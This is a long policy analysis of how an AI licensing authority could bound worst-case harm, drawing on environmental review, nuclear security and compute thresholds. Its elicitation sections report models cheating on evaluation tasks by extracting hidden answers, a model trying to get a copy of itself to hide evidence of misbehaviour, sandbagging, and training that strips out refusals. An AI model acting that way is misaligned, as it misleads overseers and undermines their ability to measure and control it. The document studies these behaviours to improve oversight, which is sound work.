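An evidence threshold would work reasonably well for parts of the AI problem. Once a tester has got past the coding agent's misuse filter, the filter's failure is no longer conjecture. A scenario in which the agent invents a kind of attack that nobody can describe would not count as foreseeable until someone showed how it might happen. But there is little evidence about a new technology, and the developer controls much of the research that could produce more. The 1986 rule partly addressed this problem by requiring agencies to obtain missing information that was essential to the choice, unless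 the cost was exorbitant, and to report responsible opposing views. If an AI authority adopted the evidence test without the duty to investigate, developers would have an incentive not to look for evidence of risks.

The Supreme Court upheld the change in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), a dispute over a ski resort in Washington State. The Forest Service thought development might shrink the local mule deer herd by 15%, while the state's game department feared a loss of more than 50%. An appeals court held that if the service could not assess the effect properly, it had to analyse the worst case, even though CEQ had by then withdrawn the rule. The justices unanimously disagreed, finding that the Act itself had never required worst-case analysis and that CEQ had a well-considered reason for abandoning it.

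While the Court was preparing its opinion, the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska and spilled more than ten million gallons of oil, which overwhelmed the clean-up. *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council and the New "Worst Case Analysis" Regulation*, a commentary on the ruling, calls the timing ironic. Tankers had run aground before, so a large spill could have passed the evidence test. The accident therefore supports applying the 1986 rule strictly more than it supports going back to the old one.

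An environmental impact statement only informs the decision, and the Supreme Court remarked that the Forest Service could have approved the resort even if the whole herd would be lost. When a license is decided under a bounding rule, however, a single scenario above $H$ is enough for a refusal. Admitting a far-fetched scenario is therefore a more serious mistake in licensing than in environmental review, so the authority has more reason to settle its cut-off before any developer applies.

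### The design basis threat

Nuclear security rules determine which scenarios count by describing the attackers a plant must defend against. This description, called the design basis threat, is a general account of the people who might try to sabotage a nuclear plant or steal its material. According to the NRC, it has been in the regulations (10 CFR 73.1) since 1979, and the agency revises it when the threat changes. The NRC's final rule (2007) requires plants to defend against these attackers "with high assurance". World Nuclear News' *NRC updates terrorism regulations* reports that the updated threat includes attackers who are willing to die and attacks by land, by water and over the internet, but excludes attacks from the air.

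Another regulation, the NRC's *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States* (1967), exempts applicants for a plant licence from designing against attacks by an enemy of the United States, "whether a foreign government or other person". In effect, this leaves defence against such enemies to the government.

The line divides responsibility between the company and the state. It doesn't depend on how bad the outcome would be, since a melted core does the same damage whoever causes it. That makes it useful for AI, where developers can reasonably object that no company can hold off a foreign intelligence service indefinitely. An authority could require the coding agent's developer to resist only criminals with accounts, organised gangs and dishonest employees. But the exemption makes the public safer only if someone else takes on the defence. If no government agency is protecting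 the developer's weights from foreign spies, the rule leaves that scenario outside the licence and nobody defends against it.

The comparison with reactors is weaker for attacks that use the model. A reactor's guards need to keep attackers out, but the coding agent's developer offers it to the public and may have several criminals among its customers on the first day. Misuse by ordinary criminals should therefore count as a normal operating condition for a popular AI product.

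### Should the worst outcome decide?

Behind the legal cut-offs is an older dispute about whether the worst outcome should decide at all. The maximin rule tells a person to compare options by their worst outcomes and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In symbols, if $u(a, s)$ is the value of taking action $a$ when the world turns out to be in state $s$, maximin selects the $a$ with the highest

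$$\min_s u(a, s).$$

The maximin rule, which selects the option with the best worst case, does not use probabilities. The philosopher John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), thought the rule suited special circumstances in which the chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares little about gains beyond what the cautious option secures, and faces hardly acceptable outcomes under the other options. Stephen Gardiner, in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), applied these conditions to environmental policy and added that the outcomes considered should be realistic. Even a defender of maximin therefore needs a cut-off for what counts as foreseeable.

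In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), the economist John Harsanyi objected that the maximin rule leads to absurd choices. In his example, a New Yorker can take a dull, badly paid job at home or a far better one in Chicago, but she would have to fly there and the plane might crash. Under maximin, she should stay in New York, however small the chance of a crash and however good the Chicago job. Harsanyi proposed weighing each outcome by its probability instead, using a personal estimate where no statistics exist.

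Harsanyi's method would change the decision on the coding agent. Suppose the agent would bring benefits worth $1.44 billion in the year, and the only serious danger is the $144 billion scenario. The benefits exceed the expected loss if the probability of that scenario is below 1%. At one in a million, the expected loss is only $144,000 and refusing the licence looks foolish, but at 10% it is $14.4 billion and granting the licence looks reckless. Harsanyi's reasoning is hard to fault when someone can tell whether the probability is above or below 1%, but often nobody can for a new kind of AI system. Nuclear experts once disagreed by a factor of billions about how likely a shutdown system was to fail, even though they could take it apart.

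Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar and former head of the White House office that reviews federal regulations, takes a position between the two. In *Maximin* (2020), he calls maximin a bad rule for regulation in general but accepts that worst cases sometimes deserve special attention. Some are likely enough, or terrible enough, that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies preventing them. In harder cases, where extreme outcomes are more probable than moderately bad ones or nobody can assign probabilities, maximin may make sense, though Sunstein advises caution if the precaution would be very expensive or would sacrifice very large gains.

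Sunstein's qualification matters a great deal for licensing because an authority can also grant a license with conditions. Requiring the developer to keep the coding agent away from hospital networks, for example, is a small burden and removes the largest multiplier in the table. A severe scenario of unknown probability is enough to justify such a condition. The authority should want better evidence that the scenario could happen before it refuses the agent outright, because customers would then lose everything the agent would do for them.

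Refusing a license can also have a worst case. For example, a criminal might find a flaw in a hospital's software that a coding agent would have found first if it had been licensed. Maximin does not clearly settle the choice when both options could end badly, so the decision may depend on which side describes its disaster more vividly.

### Why one scenario is not enough

At Three Mile Island, a small leak caused the kind of damage that designers had expected only from a large pipe break. Premise 2, that the bound covers every lesser case, is at least as doubtful for AI as for reactors, because the most capable model may not be the most harmful one.

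Suppose that a developer sells two versions of its agent, and that 1,000 people try to use each for crime. The stronger version could help each person do $10 million of damage, but customers must prove their identity and the filters stop all but one of the 1,000, so the total damage is $10 million. The weaker version could help each person do only $1 million of damage, but it is free and its filters stop only half of them, so the total is $500 million. An authority that examined the stronger version and assumed the weaker one was safer would miss that the weaker one does 50 times as much damage.

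In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) draw on their experience with safety-critical systems such as aircraft controls. They argue that AI safety commitments should cover representative risks as well as the worst ones, because a minor risk can become intolerable when it recurs on a vast scale. Some of the harms that worry them don't require a highly capable model or a malicious user, such as a flood of mediocre information that erodes trust in institutions.

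If one scenario cannot stand for all the others, the authority can examine several. Let $x$ be a complete scenario, with an answer to each of the six questions, and let $F$ be the set of scenarios that count as foreseeable. The authority picks $x_1, \dots, x_K$ from $F$ and grants the licence if

$$\max\{h(x_1), \dots, h(x_K)\} \le H.$$

Premise 2 now requires only that every scenario in $F$ does no more harm than at least one of the scenarios examined. This is easier to satisfy than the original premise, which relied on a single case. It also avoids the absurd combination of six worst assumptions, because each scenario can be severe in its own way and still be coherent.

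In one scenario for the coding agent, criminals open accounts while the misuse filter is down. With the multipliers from the table, the damage is $6 \times 5 \times \$10$ million, or $300 million, which is over the limit. If identity checks cut the multiplier for criminals from six to two, the damage falls to $100 million and the agent just passes. In another scenario, many copies make the same mistake on live systems and cause $120 million in damage. This needs a different remedy, perhaps a rule that a person must approve each change to a live system. The authority should also examine theft of the weights, use by the developer's own staff with wide permissions, and the cheaper version of the agent. If it tested only a single composite worst case, it would learn that the agent fails but not which safeguard would help.

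Using a set of scenarios also has weaknesses. Engineers of other complex systems use several bounding events, such as the largest credible tsunami and the heaviest object that might strike a reactor building. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that anyone can easily list enough such events for AI, where events vary along many more dimensions. The number of scenarios doesn't prove much either. When a commenter suggested that CEQ require a "spectrum of events" instead of the worst case, CEQ replied that credible evidence should determine the scope of an analysis, not a number fixed in advance.

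Testing each scenario separately can also hide the total risk. Koessler and colleagues give the example of US rocket launches, where regulators used to limit the risk from explosive debris, toxic release and blast to 30 in a million each. They later replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. The total risk allowed stayed about the same, but under separate limits, each new danger added to the list would have raised it. An AI authority that examines ten scenarios needs a limit on their combined risk, because a system could pass all ten tests and still be too dangerous overall.

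### Who should choose the scenarios?

The developer knows the system best but also has the strongest interest in listing only mild scenarios. Koessler and colleagues warn that risk limits encourage companies to produce artificially low estimates, and that this is easy because the estimates are uncertain. A developer that chooses the scenarios can get a low estimate even more easily by leaving out the severe ones. A reviewer can challenge an optimistic number but may never notice a missing scenario.

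The regulator cannot simply take over writing the scenarios, because it lacks some of the necessary information. According to Koessler and colleagues, companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have intelligence about society's weak points and about the numbers, abilities and motives of malicious actors. For example, the coding agent's developer may know that customers routinely give it passwords to live systems, and a government may know that a criminal group is looking for that kind of access. Unless they share this information, neither would write the most important scenario, in which the group gets those passwords through the agent.

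Regulators can also avoid considering scenarios they find unwelcome. Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japan's nuclear governance before the Fukushima accident, which found that formal compliance concealed "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. In the American debate over worst-case analysis, a commenter asked whether agencies resisted it because they did not want to admit the harm their favoured projects might do. The Council on Environmental Quality answered that the new rule would not let agencies avoid considering such harm.

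Under a design basis threat, the regulator describes the attackers and the company shows that it can resist them. A similar division of work seems reasonable for AI. The regulator would publish a minimum set of scenarios for all developers of similar systems, so that no company could gain an advantage by considering fewer scenarios than its competitors. Each developer would have to add any scenario that its own tests or customer data make credible, and would be penalized for concealing one. Koessler and colleagues recommend outside assessors and suggest giving each of them only one step of a scenario to estimate, so that nobody can adjust the final figure to suit the company.

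Outsiders should be able to propose scenarios too. Bloomfield and Rushby want an open assessment of hazards, partly because the dangers that experts choose may not be the ones that concern the public. The assessment can't be completely open, because a detailed scenario can serve as instructions for an attack. The NRC's *Design Basis Threat* (2005) describes attackers publicly in general terms and leaves the details of their abilities to restricted documents. An AI authority could do the same, and publish its reasons for each type of scenario it excludes. If an excluded scenario later happens, the public can see whether the authority never thought of it, lacked evidence for it, or knew about it and left it to someone else.

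## How is the upper limit of a model's capability measured?

Every scenario for an AI system includes an assumption about what the model can do. Testers estimate this capability by giving the model tasks, and the estimate depends on how skilfully they do it. Researchers use the term "elicitation" for getting a model to show the most it can do, through prompts, tools, further training or more computation.

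### Why a test gives only a lower limit

A model that breaks into a practice network has shown that it can break into networks of that kind, but a model that fails may either lack the ability or have been tested badly. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) therefore distinguishes exhibiting a capability from possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it performs well on a representative set of tasks. It possesses the capability if it would do so under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that doesn't supply the ability itself. Asking a model to translate like a professional is reasonable, but pasting in a French–English dictionary is not. Since nobody can try every prompt, it is hard to show that a model doesn't possess a capability.

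Let $m(x)$ be the model's performance under elicitation method $x$, a particular combination of prompt, computation, extra training and harness (the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated attempts). Testers try a set of methods $T$. Users and attackers will try a set $U$ while the licence runs. Then

$$c_T = \max_{x \in T} m(x), \qquad c_{\max} = \max_{x \in U} m(x).$$

If users can do everything the testers did, then $c_T \le c_{\max}$, so the test result is a lower limit. Premise 1 of the bounding rule, that the bound is an upper limit, holds only if no method in $U$ beats the best one in $T$. Testing the model cannot prove this, because it depends on what other people will try later. Testers can make it more believable by using methods that few attackers could match.

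### Switching off the safeguards

A model that refuses to answer scores zero whether or not it could answer correctly, so testers start by removing the refusals. OpenAI did this before August 2025, when it released gpt-oss, an open-weight model that anyone can download and alter. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that the released version scored zero on a set of questions about creating biological threats because it refused them. They then trained a copy with rewards for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and its general abilities stayed intact. After further training in biology, it beat the human experts' score of about 20% on the same questions.

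Users of a hosted model can't retrain it in this way, but they may find prompts that get round the refusals. Testers of hosted models therefore also ask for versions without safeguards. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, received a "railfree" version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol alongside the final one. An authority needs results from both versions, because those from the version without safeguards indicate how much harm is possible if the safeguards fail, and the difference between the two indicates how much the licence depends on the safeguards.

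### Better harnesses

In the summer of 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 13.3% on the public games of ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of this low score to the official harness. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. It also dropped the oldest moves once the record of play grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used summaries instead of dropping old moves, the score rose to 38.3%, and the model wrote only a sixth as much text.

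The gap was as striking for the next model, GPT-6 Astra. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two best scores on the same day, 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's own methods for managing memory. The higher-scoring run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 against $26,000. In the Standard harness, the score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed. In the other harness, it never fell below 96.7%, even with reasoning switched off.

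ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness because it treats every company's model alike, which makes sense for ranking models. An authority looking for an upper limit should use the higher score, since attackers will choose whichever harness works best. The games don't measure danger, but the same problem can arise in tests that do. OpenAI also had a reason to investigate a disappointing score on a public benchmark, but a developer would have no such reason to investigate a low score on a licensing test of hacking ability.

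### More computation

Testers usually cap how many tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) an agent may use on a task. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found that these caps can hide a good deal of ability. In March 2026, *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study by AISI and the testing firm Irregular, reported that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the cap rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million.

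A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. As eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out, it doesn't measure how long the model runs. The 80% time horizon is shorter because the model has to succeed 80% of the time.

In July, AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimated models' 80% horizons for cyber tasks, meaning the length of task they complete 80% of the time. For the best models, raising the token cap from 2.5 million to 50 million lengthened the horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a low cap cuts off the longest tasks first, and the resulting failures look like a lack of ability. One simulated network would take a human expert about 20 hours to break through, and no model managed it with less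 than 30 million tokens. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that a fixed cap can understate models' capability more as they advance.

Attackers can afford these token budgets. At 50 million tokens, AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. The success rate rose by roughly the same amount each time the budget doubled. AISI illustrates this with a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and 30% of the time at 50 million. That is a gain of 25 percentage points over about 4.6 doublings, or 5.4 points per doubling. If the trend continued, an attacker who spent ten times as much as the testers would succeed about 48% of the time.

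If success stops rising as the budget grows, that is some evidence of a ceiling. AISI found such a plateau on a healthcare benchmark, where every model levelled off within its usual budget, probably because extra computation helps most when an agent can check its own work. AISI is now trying to define minimum budgets by checking where success levels off. But the harness may cause a plateau. Earlier cyber agents levelled off partly because they lost track of what they had done, and AISI had to give its agents a way to summarise their history before they could use the larger budgets.

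### Training the model as an attacker would

In OpenAI's study, Wallace and colleagues removed gpt-oss's refusals and also trained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker with expert staff and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but not enough to build such a model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning, which repeatedly rewards a model for successful attempts.

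For biology, the model learned to search the web while reasoning. It trained on biology questions and on laboratory protocols into which another model had inserted errors. For hacking, it trained on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of text.

OpenAI compared the retrained gpt-oss with o3, a model it had rated below "High", its threshold for significantly increasing existing risks of severe harm. The retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On further tests run with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, the two were about equal on average. In the hacking tests, the training made no clear difference and gpt-oss stayed behind o3. No model could get through the simulated networks in those tests without hints.

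OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the retrained model did not reach High in either field, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The company then released the original model.

This is much better evidence for an upper limit than a test of the released model, because few attackers in 2025 had training methods as good as OpenAI's. But the conclusion depends on o3 having been safely below High, and the margin may have been small, since OpenAI was already treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology.

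Wallace and colleagues also list ways they may have fallen short. Their training data was limited and included no real, previously unknown software flaws. Their harness was simple, and they did not restore the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Most hacking failures came from general weaknesses, such as misjudging time limits or giving up on a promising approach. They took this as a sign that more hacking practice would not help much. That is plausible, but a better harness could correct some of these weaknesses, as one did a year later when GPT-5.6 Sol kept losing its train of thought.

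Repeated attempts could also make up for a lack of skill. One estimate is that gpt-oss would solve 75% of the professional challenges if it had 367 attempts at each. An attacker searching published code for flaws could make that many, but on a live network, hundreds of failed attempts would probably alert the defenders.

### Improvements after release

Once the weights are public, attackers can combine them with any technique that researchers invent later. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, tried to estimate how much such techniques add. Their measure is the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose that a model trained with computation $C$ performs as well, once improved, as an unimproved model trained with $C'$. The gain is then

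$$\frac{C'}{C}.$$

In one example, a language model proposed 100 solutions to each maths problem and a second copy, trained to spot correct answers, picked the best. This let a small model outperform one that had taken about 26 times as much computation to train. Training the checker took about 0.05% as much computation as the original training.

Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues surveyed had a gain of more than 5, and some more than 20. The extra training typically cost less than 1% of the original training. These figures are rough because they come from other researchers' papers, which tend to report the tests where a technique does best. Many of the techniques also help only with a narrow kind of task. The figures describe the models of 2023, and developers have since built some of the techniques into their products. For instance, OpenAI now trains its models to reason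 before they answer, so telling them to think step by step probably adds less than it did.

Davidson and colleagues conclude that developers should treat measured capability as a lower limit and keep what they call a safety buffer. If $c_{\text{unacceptable}}$ is the level that an authority will not accept, the rule is

$$c_T + \delta \le c_{\text{unacceptable}},$$

where $\delta$ is the safety margin. It has to cover everything that users will get out of the model and testers did not, and no theory gives its size. The experiments with larger budgets suggest that it should be big. An authority that relied on AISI's 2-hour horizon would have needed to allow for a sevenfold increase just to cover attackers who spend more on tokens.

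The margin can be smaller if the developer can watch how people use the model and stop dangerous modifications. This is a reason to license hosted models on easier terms than open-weight ones.

### When the model cheats

A test result is a lower limit on a model's capability only if the model got it without cheating. METR ran into this problem in June 2026 when it measured GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon. The test consists of more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR scored such attempts.

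| How METR scored cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

The middle interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. It is so wide because excluding the cheating removed all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

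METR usually counts cheating as failure, which makes sense for measuring what a model has shown it can do honestly. But this may set an upper limit too low, since a model that cheated on a task might also have been able to solve it. Counting cheating as success can set the limit too high, because stealing the answer to a programming problem doesn't show that the model could have written the program. For a licence that covers hacking, though, the cheating is itself evidence of capability, since finding and exploiting flaws in a test environment is a skill that attackers want.

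METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. It relied on other benchmark scores and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which made a much stronger model unlikely. This inference is reasonable, but it doesn't measure the upper limit. OpenAI, whose model was under review, supplied the scores, and the trend is a poor guide if capability jumps.

### When the model underperforms on purpose

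A model that can recognise a test could also score below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. Developers could train a model to do this, much as Volkswagen hid its cars' emissions from inspectors. A model might also sandbag without anyone intending it to, if it had goals of its own and predicted that a high score would lead to restrictions.

METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment and show considerable awareness of its situation. OpenAI also told METR of incidents inside the company, including some in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. None of this shows that the model held back on METR's tasks, where it was trying to score too high. METR found it reassuring that the misconduct was so easy to see. It would worry more if a future model appeared much better behaved, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

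Sandbagging weakens negative results in a way that ordinary errors do not, because the more capable a model is, the better it may be at hiding what it can do. Suppose that an authority starts with a 20% suspicion that a model is dangerous, that a harmless model always passes the test, and that a dangerous one slips through 5% of the time. After a pass, the probability that the model is dangerous falls to

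$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.05}{0.2 \times 0.05 + 0.8} \approx 1.2\%.$$

If a dangerous model could fool the testers half the time, the same pass would lower the probability that the model is dangerous only to about 11%. The numbers are invented, but real testers seldom know how often a dangerous model would pass.

Further training can expose a model's hidden abilities. To test how well this works, Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to do well at coding, mathematics and other tasks when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then used further training to try to recover the hidden ability without the password.

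On tasks that required long answers, training on a single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden ability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Recovering one ability often brought back others, even when those had a different password.

The method worked less well when good examples were unavailable. Examples from a mediocre model left much of the ability hidden, no matter how many the researchers used. Reinforcement learning, which needs only a way to tell good answers from bad, worked if the locked model sometimes answered correctly. In mathematics, the locked model was imitating a model so weak that it rarely gave a correct answer, so the training had few correct answers to reward.

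That is a serious limitation for licensing, because the abilities an authority most needs to rule out may exceed what human experts can demonstrate. A password is also a simple, artificial way to hide an ability. In a small experiment with models that were locked from the start of training, recovery took two to four times as much data. Greenblatt and colleagues did not study developers who deliberately make a model resist this kind of training, so an authority can place little reliance on their results when an applicant is dishonest.

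### What may an authority infer from a negative result?

A negative result shows only that the model, with its safeguards removed, did not do the dangerous thing in the harnesses tested, within a given budget and after a given amount of extra training. An authority can base a licence on that result if the test conditions were at least as favourable to the model as those an attacker could create, and if the model performed well below the unacceptable level.

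An underestimate of a model's capability matters less when the measured level is far below the dangerous one. METR earlier estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes, and judged it a low-risk improvement on earlier models. Multiplying that horizon by seven, to allow for the largest effect AISI saw from bigger budgets, gives about 19 hours. METR's conclusion still holds if the danger lies in projects that take people months. The same multiplication raises GPT-5.6 Sol's lowest estimate to 79 hours, far longer than any task in the test, so concluding that the model is low-risk would require harder tests or another kind of evidence.

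The authority can also ask the testers to show that their methods work. They could hide an ability in a copy of the model, as Greenblatt and colleagues did, and ask a separate team to recover it. If that team can't, its failure to find a dangerous ability in the real model is weak evidence that none exists. Recovering the hidden ability would make that evidence stronger, though a naturally hidden ability may be harder to find.

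An authority shouldn't assume that developers already practice full elicitation. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that only seven of the twelve companies with published safety policies included it.

For a hosted model, the authority can make some of the test conditions part of the licence. If testers gave the invented coding agent up to 50 million tokens per task and no extra training, the licence could forbid customers from exceeding that budget or retraining the model. The authority then has to guess less about what attackers will try, because the developer can largely enforce these limits, although a determined group could divide a long task among many accounts. The developer of an open-weight model cannot enforce such limits after release, so the test results have to hold against every later harness and training method for as long as anyone keeps a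 copy of the weights.

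## Can a limit on size serve as the bound?

Tests give a lower limit on a model's capability, but a bounding rule needs an upper one. Size looks more promising because developers can count both the arithmetic operations used to train a model and the requests it handles in use. The worst case for a chemical plant starts from a similar count, the tonnes in its largest tank. An authority could copy that approach if a limit on operations or requests also limited the harm.

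### Counting the computation in training

The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a step of arithmetic such as multiplying two decimal numbers. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one A100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about $1.9 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP in a week. At that rate, a training run of $10^{26}$ FLOP would take 10,000 chips about a year. They estimate that renting the chips would cost around 70 million dollars for that run and around 7 million for a run of $10^{25}$ FLOP.

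The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. A 2023 US executive order set its threshold at $10^{26}$, and the Senate bill on AI risk evaluation uses the same figure. Crossing these thresholds mostly triggers duties to notify, test and report.

The case for counting operations rests on patterns known as scaling laws. As developers use more computation in training, a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts data such as the next word of a text, falls in a regular way. Models with lower loss tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more harm. Heim and Koessler stress that each of these links is loose, and they call training computation a "very crude proxy for risk". Larger models have done worse than smaller ones at some tasks, at least for a while, and the harm also depends on who is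 using the model and how well society can defend itself.

They still consider the amount of computation used in training the best first filter available. A developer can estimate it before training begins, so an authority can act before the model exists. A cloud company that rents out chips can check it without seeing the developer's data or design. The limit is also hard to cheat, because a developer who cuts computation without improving its methods gets a weaker model. Since more computation costs more money, a high threshold spares universities and small companies.

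In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) argues that thresholds on training compute are shortsighted and likely to fail. None of the policies that set them explains why the threshold is $10^{25}$ or $10^{26}$ operations rather than some other number. Some harms, such as toxic text and leaks of private data, increase with model size even in models far below either threshold. Small models also keep overtaking large ones. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms BLOOM, which has 176 billion. Hooker attributes much of the recent progress to cleaner data and better training methods.

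Comparing parameter counts doesn't quite settle the matter, because a small model trained on a lot of text can use as much computation as a large one trained on little. But Hooker's main point, that capability per operation keeps changing, is well supported.

Heim and Koessler reply that a filter doesn't need to be precise. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, requires risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users, a threshold that doesn't have to mark the exact point where danger begins. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) similarly distinguishes a duty to register a model, which does little damage if the threshold is badly placed, from a rule that stops a deployment, which needs careful cost-benefit analysis and criteria that can change. Koessler and colleagues conclude that thresholds of this kind should never set the conditions for allowing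 a risky activity.

This defence works for models above the line, since someone will examine them properly, but it is weaker for models below it. If a licensing law applies only above $10^{26}$ operations, every smaller model goes ahead without examination. The filter then works as a bounding rule for all smaller models, whether or not that was intended, and the public is relying on premise 1, that the bound is really an upper limit.

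### How quickly the limit decays

Suppose that training becomes more efficient by a factor $r$ each year. A capability that once took $C_0$ operations then takes, after $t$ years,

$$C(t) = \frac{C_0}{r^t}.$$

If $r$ is 3, what took $10^{26}$ operations takes about $1.1 \times 10^{25}$ two years later, just above the EU's line. If $r$ is 6, it takes about $2.8 \times 10^{24}$, well below that line.

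| Efficiency gain per year | Operations needed after two years | Time for $10^{26}$ to shrink to $10^{25}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | $2.5 \times 10^{25}$ | 40 months |
| 3 times | $1.1 \times 10^{25}$ | 25 months |
| 6 times | $2.8 \times 10^{24}$ | 15 months |
| 10 times | $1.0 \times 10^{24}$ | 12 months |
| 20 times | $2.5 \times 10^{23}$ | 9 months |
| 60 times | $2.8 \times 10^{22}$ | 7 months |

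Researchers have defended every rate in the table, at least as part of a plausible range. The figure of 3 comes from an older study of models released between 2012 and 2023. The figure of 6 comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who work at the research organisation Epoch AI and at Google DeepMind. They combined results from 38 benchmarks into a single capability score for each of 179 models, and then assumed that a model's score $S$ depends on its training computation $F$ like this:

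$$S = k \ln F + b.$$

Here $k$ is how much capability extra computation adds, and $b$ is the quality of the methods and data. They found an average $k$ of 0.168 by comparing models of different sizes within three of Meta's Llama families, where the training recipe stays the same. Among the most capable models, $b$ rose by about 0.297 a year. A year's improvement in methods therefore had the same effect as multiplying the computation by $e^{0.297/0.168}$, or about 6.

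The result is very sensitive to $k$. Two of the Llama families give yearly gains of 4x and 5x, while the third gives 20x, and Ho and colleagues don't know why. Their full range runs from no gain to 50x per year.

Another estimate from the same month is much higher. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, estimates how quickly the computation that later developers need to match a given level of capability falls. For each level, it draws a line through the models that reached that level with less computation than any before them. The median line falls by a factor of 16 a year, and an average weighted by the author's own judgement gives a factor of 60. For the following year, the author expects a factor of about 20, with an 80% range from 2 to 200.

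MIRI's question is the better one for licensing. An authority that exempts small models needs to know the least computation with which anyone could build a dangerous one, so the most efficient method matters more than the typical one. But the lines pass through very few data points. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that the same approach has produced estimates as absurd as a 30,000-fold efficiency gain per year. It also warns that developers may tune models to do well on benchmarks, which would make efficiency gains look faster than they are. Its best guess is about a 10-fold gain per year, with an 80% range from 2 to 50.

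Small training runs may miss some of the measured gain. Epoch AI describes an experiment that compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at $10^{15}$ operations and 26 times as efficient at $3 \times 10^{16}$. If other improvements also help large runs most, a developer who stays below the threshold benefits less than the table suggests, and the threshold lasts longer. But these runs were tiny by modern standards, so they are weak evidence about models trained with close to $10^{25}$ operations.

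Distillation helps small developers in particular. It trains a small model (the student) to imitate a larger one (the teacher), so that the student gets much of the benefit without repeating the original training. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities for about 3% of the computation. A threshold that counts only the student's own training will miss most of the computation behind it. To address this, the EU's law suggests that developers also count the computation they spend on fine-tuning and on generating training data. But if the teacher is another company's model, the developer may not know how much computation was used to train it.

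Chips are getting cheaper too. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites a yearly improvement of about 1.3 times in operations per dollar. Combined with a sixfold gain in efficiency, this cuts the price of a given capability by a factor of 7.8 each year. A training run that costs $70 million today would cost about $1.2 million in two years, which thousands of companies and some criminal groups could afford.

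### Can the authority keep moving the line?

The obvious remedy is to lower the threshold as efficiency improves. The European Commission can do this without going back to the full Parliament, as *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) notes. To keep pace with a sixfold annual gain, it would have to lower a threshold of $10^{25}$ to about $1.7 \times 10^{24}$ after one year and $2.8 \times 10^{23}$ after two.

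Each cut to the threshold would bring in many more models, and the number above it is already growing. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that by the end of 2028, about 165 models will have passed $10^{25}$ operations and 81 will have passed $10^{26}$, even if the thresholds stay the same. Most of the additional models would probably be harmless, so Heim and Koessler think the threshold might need to rise if experience shows that models just above it pose little risk. An authority can face pressure both to lower the threshold and to raise it, because a count of operations alone cannot separate the dangerous models from the rest.

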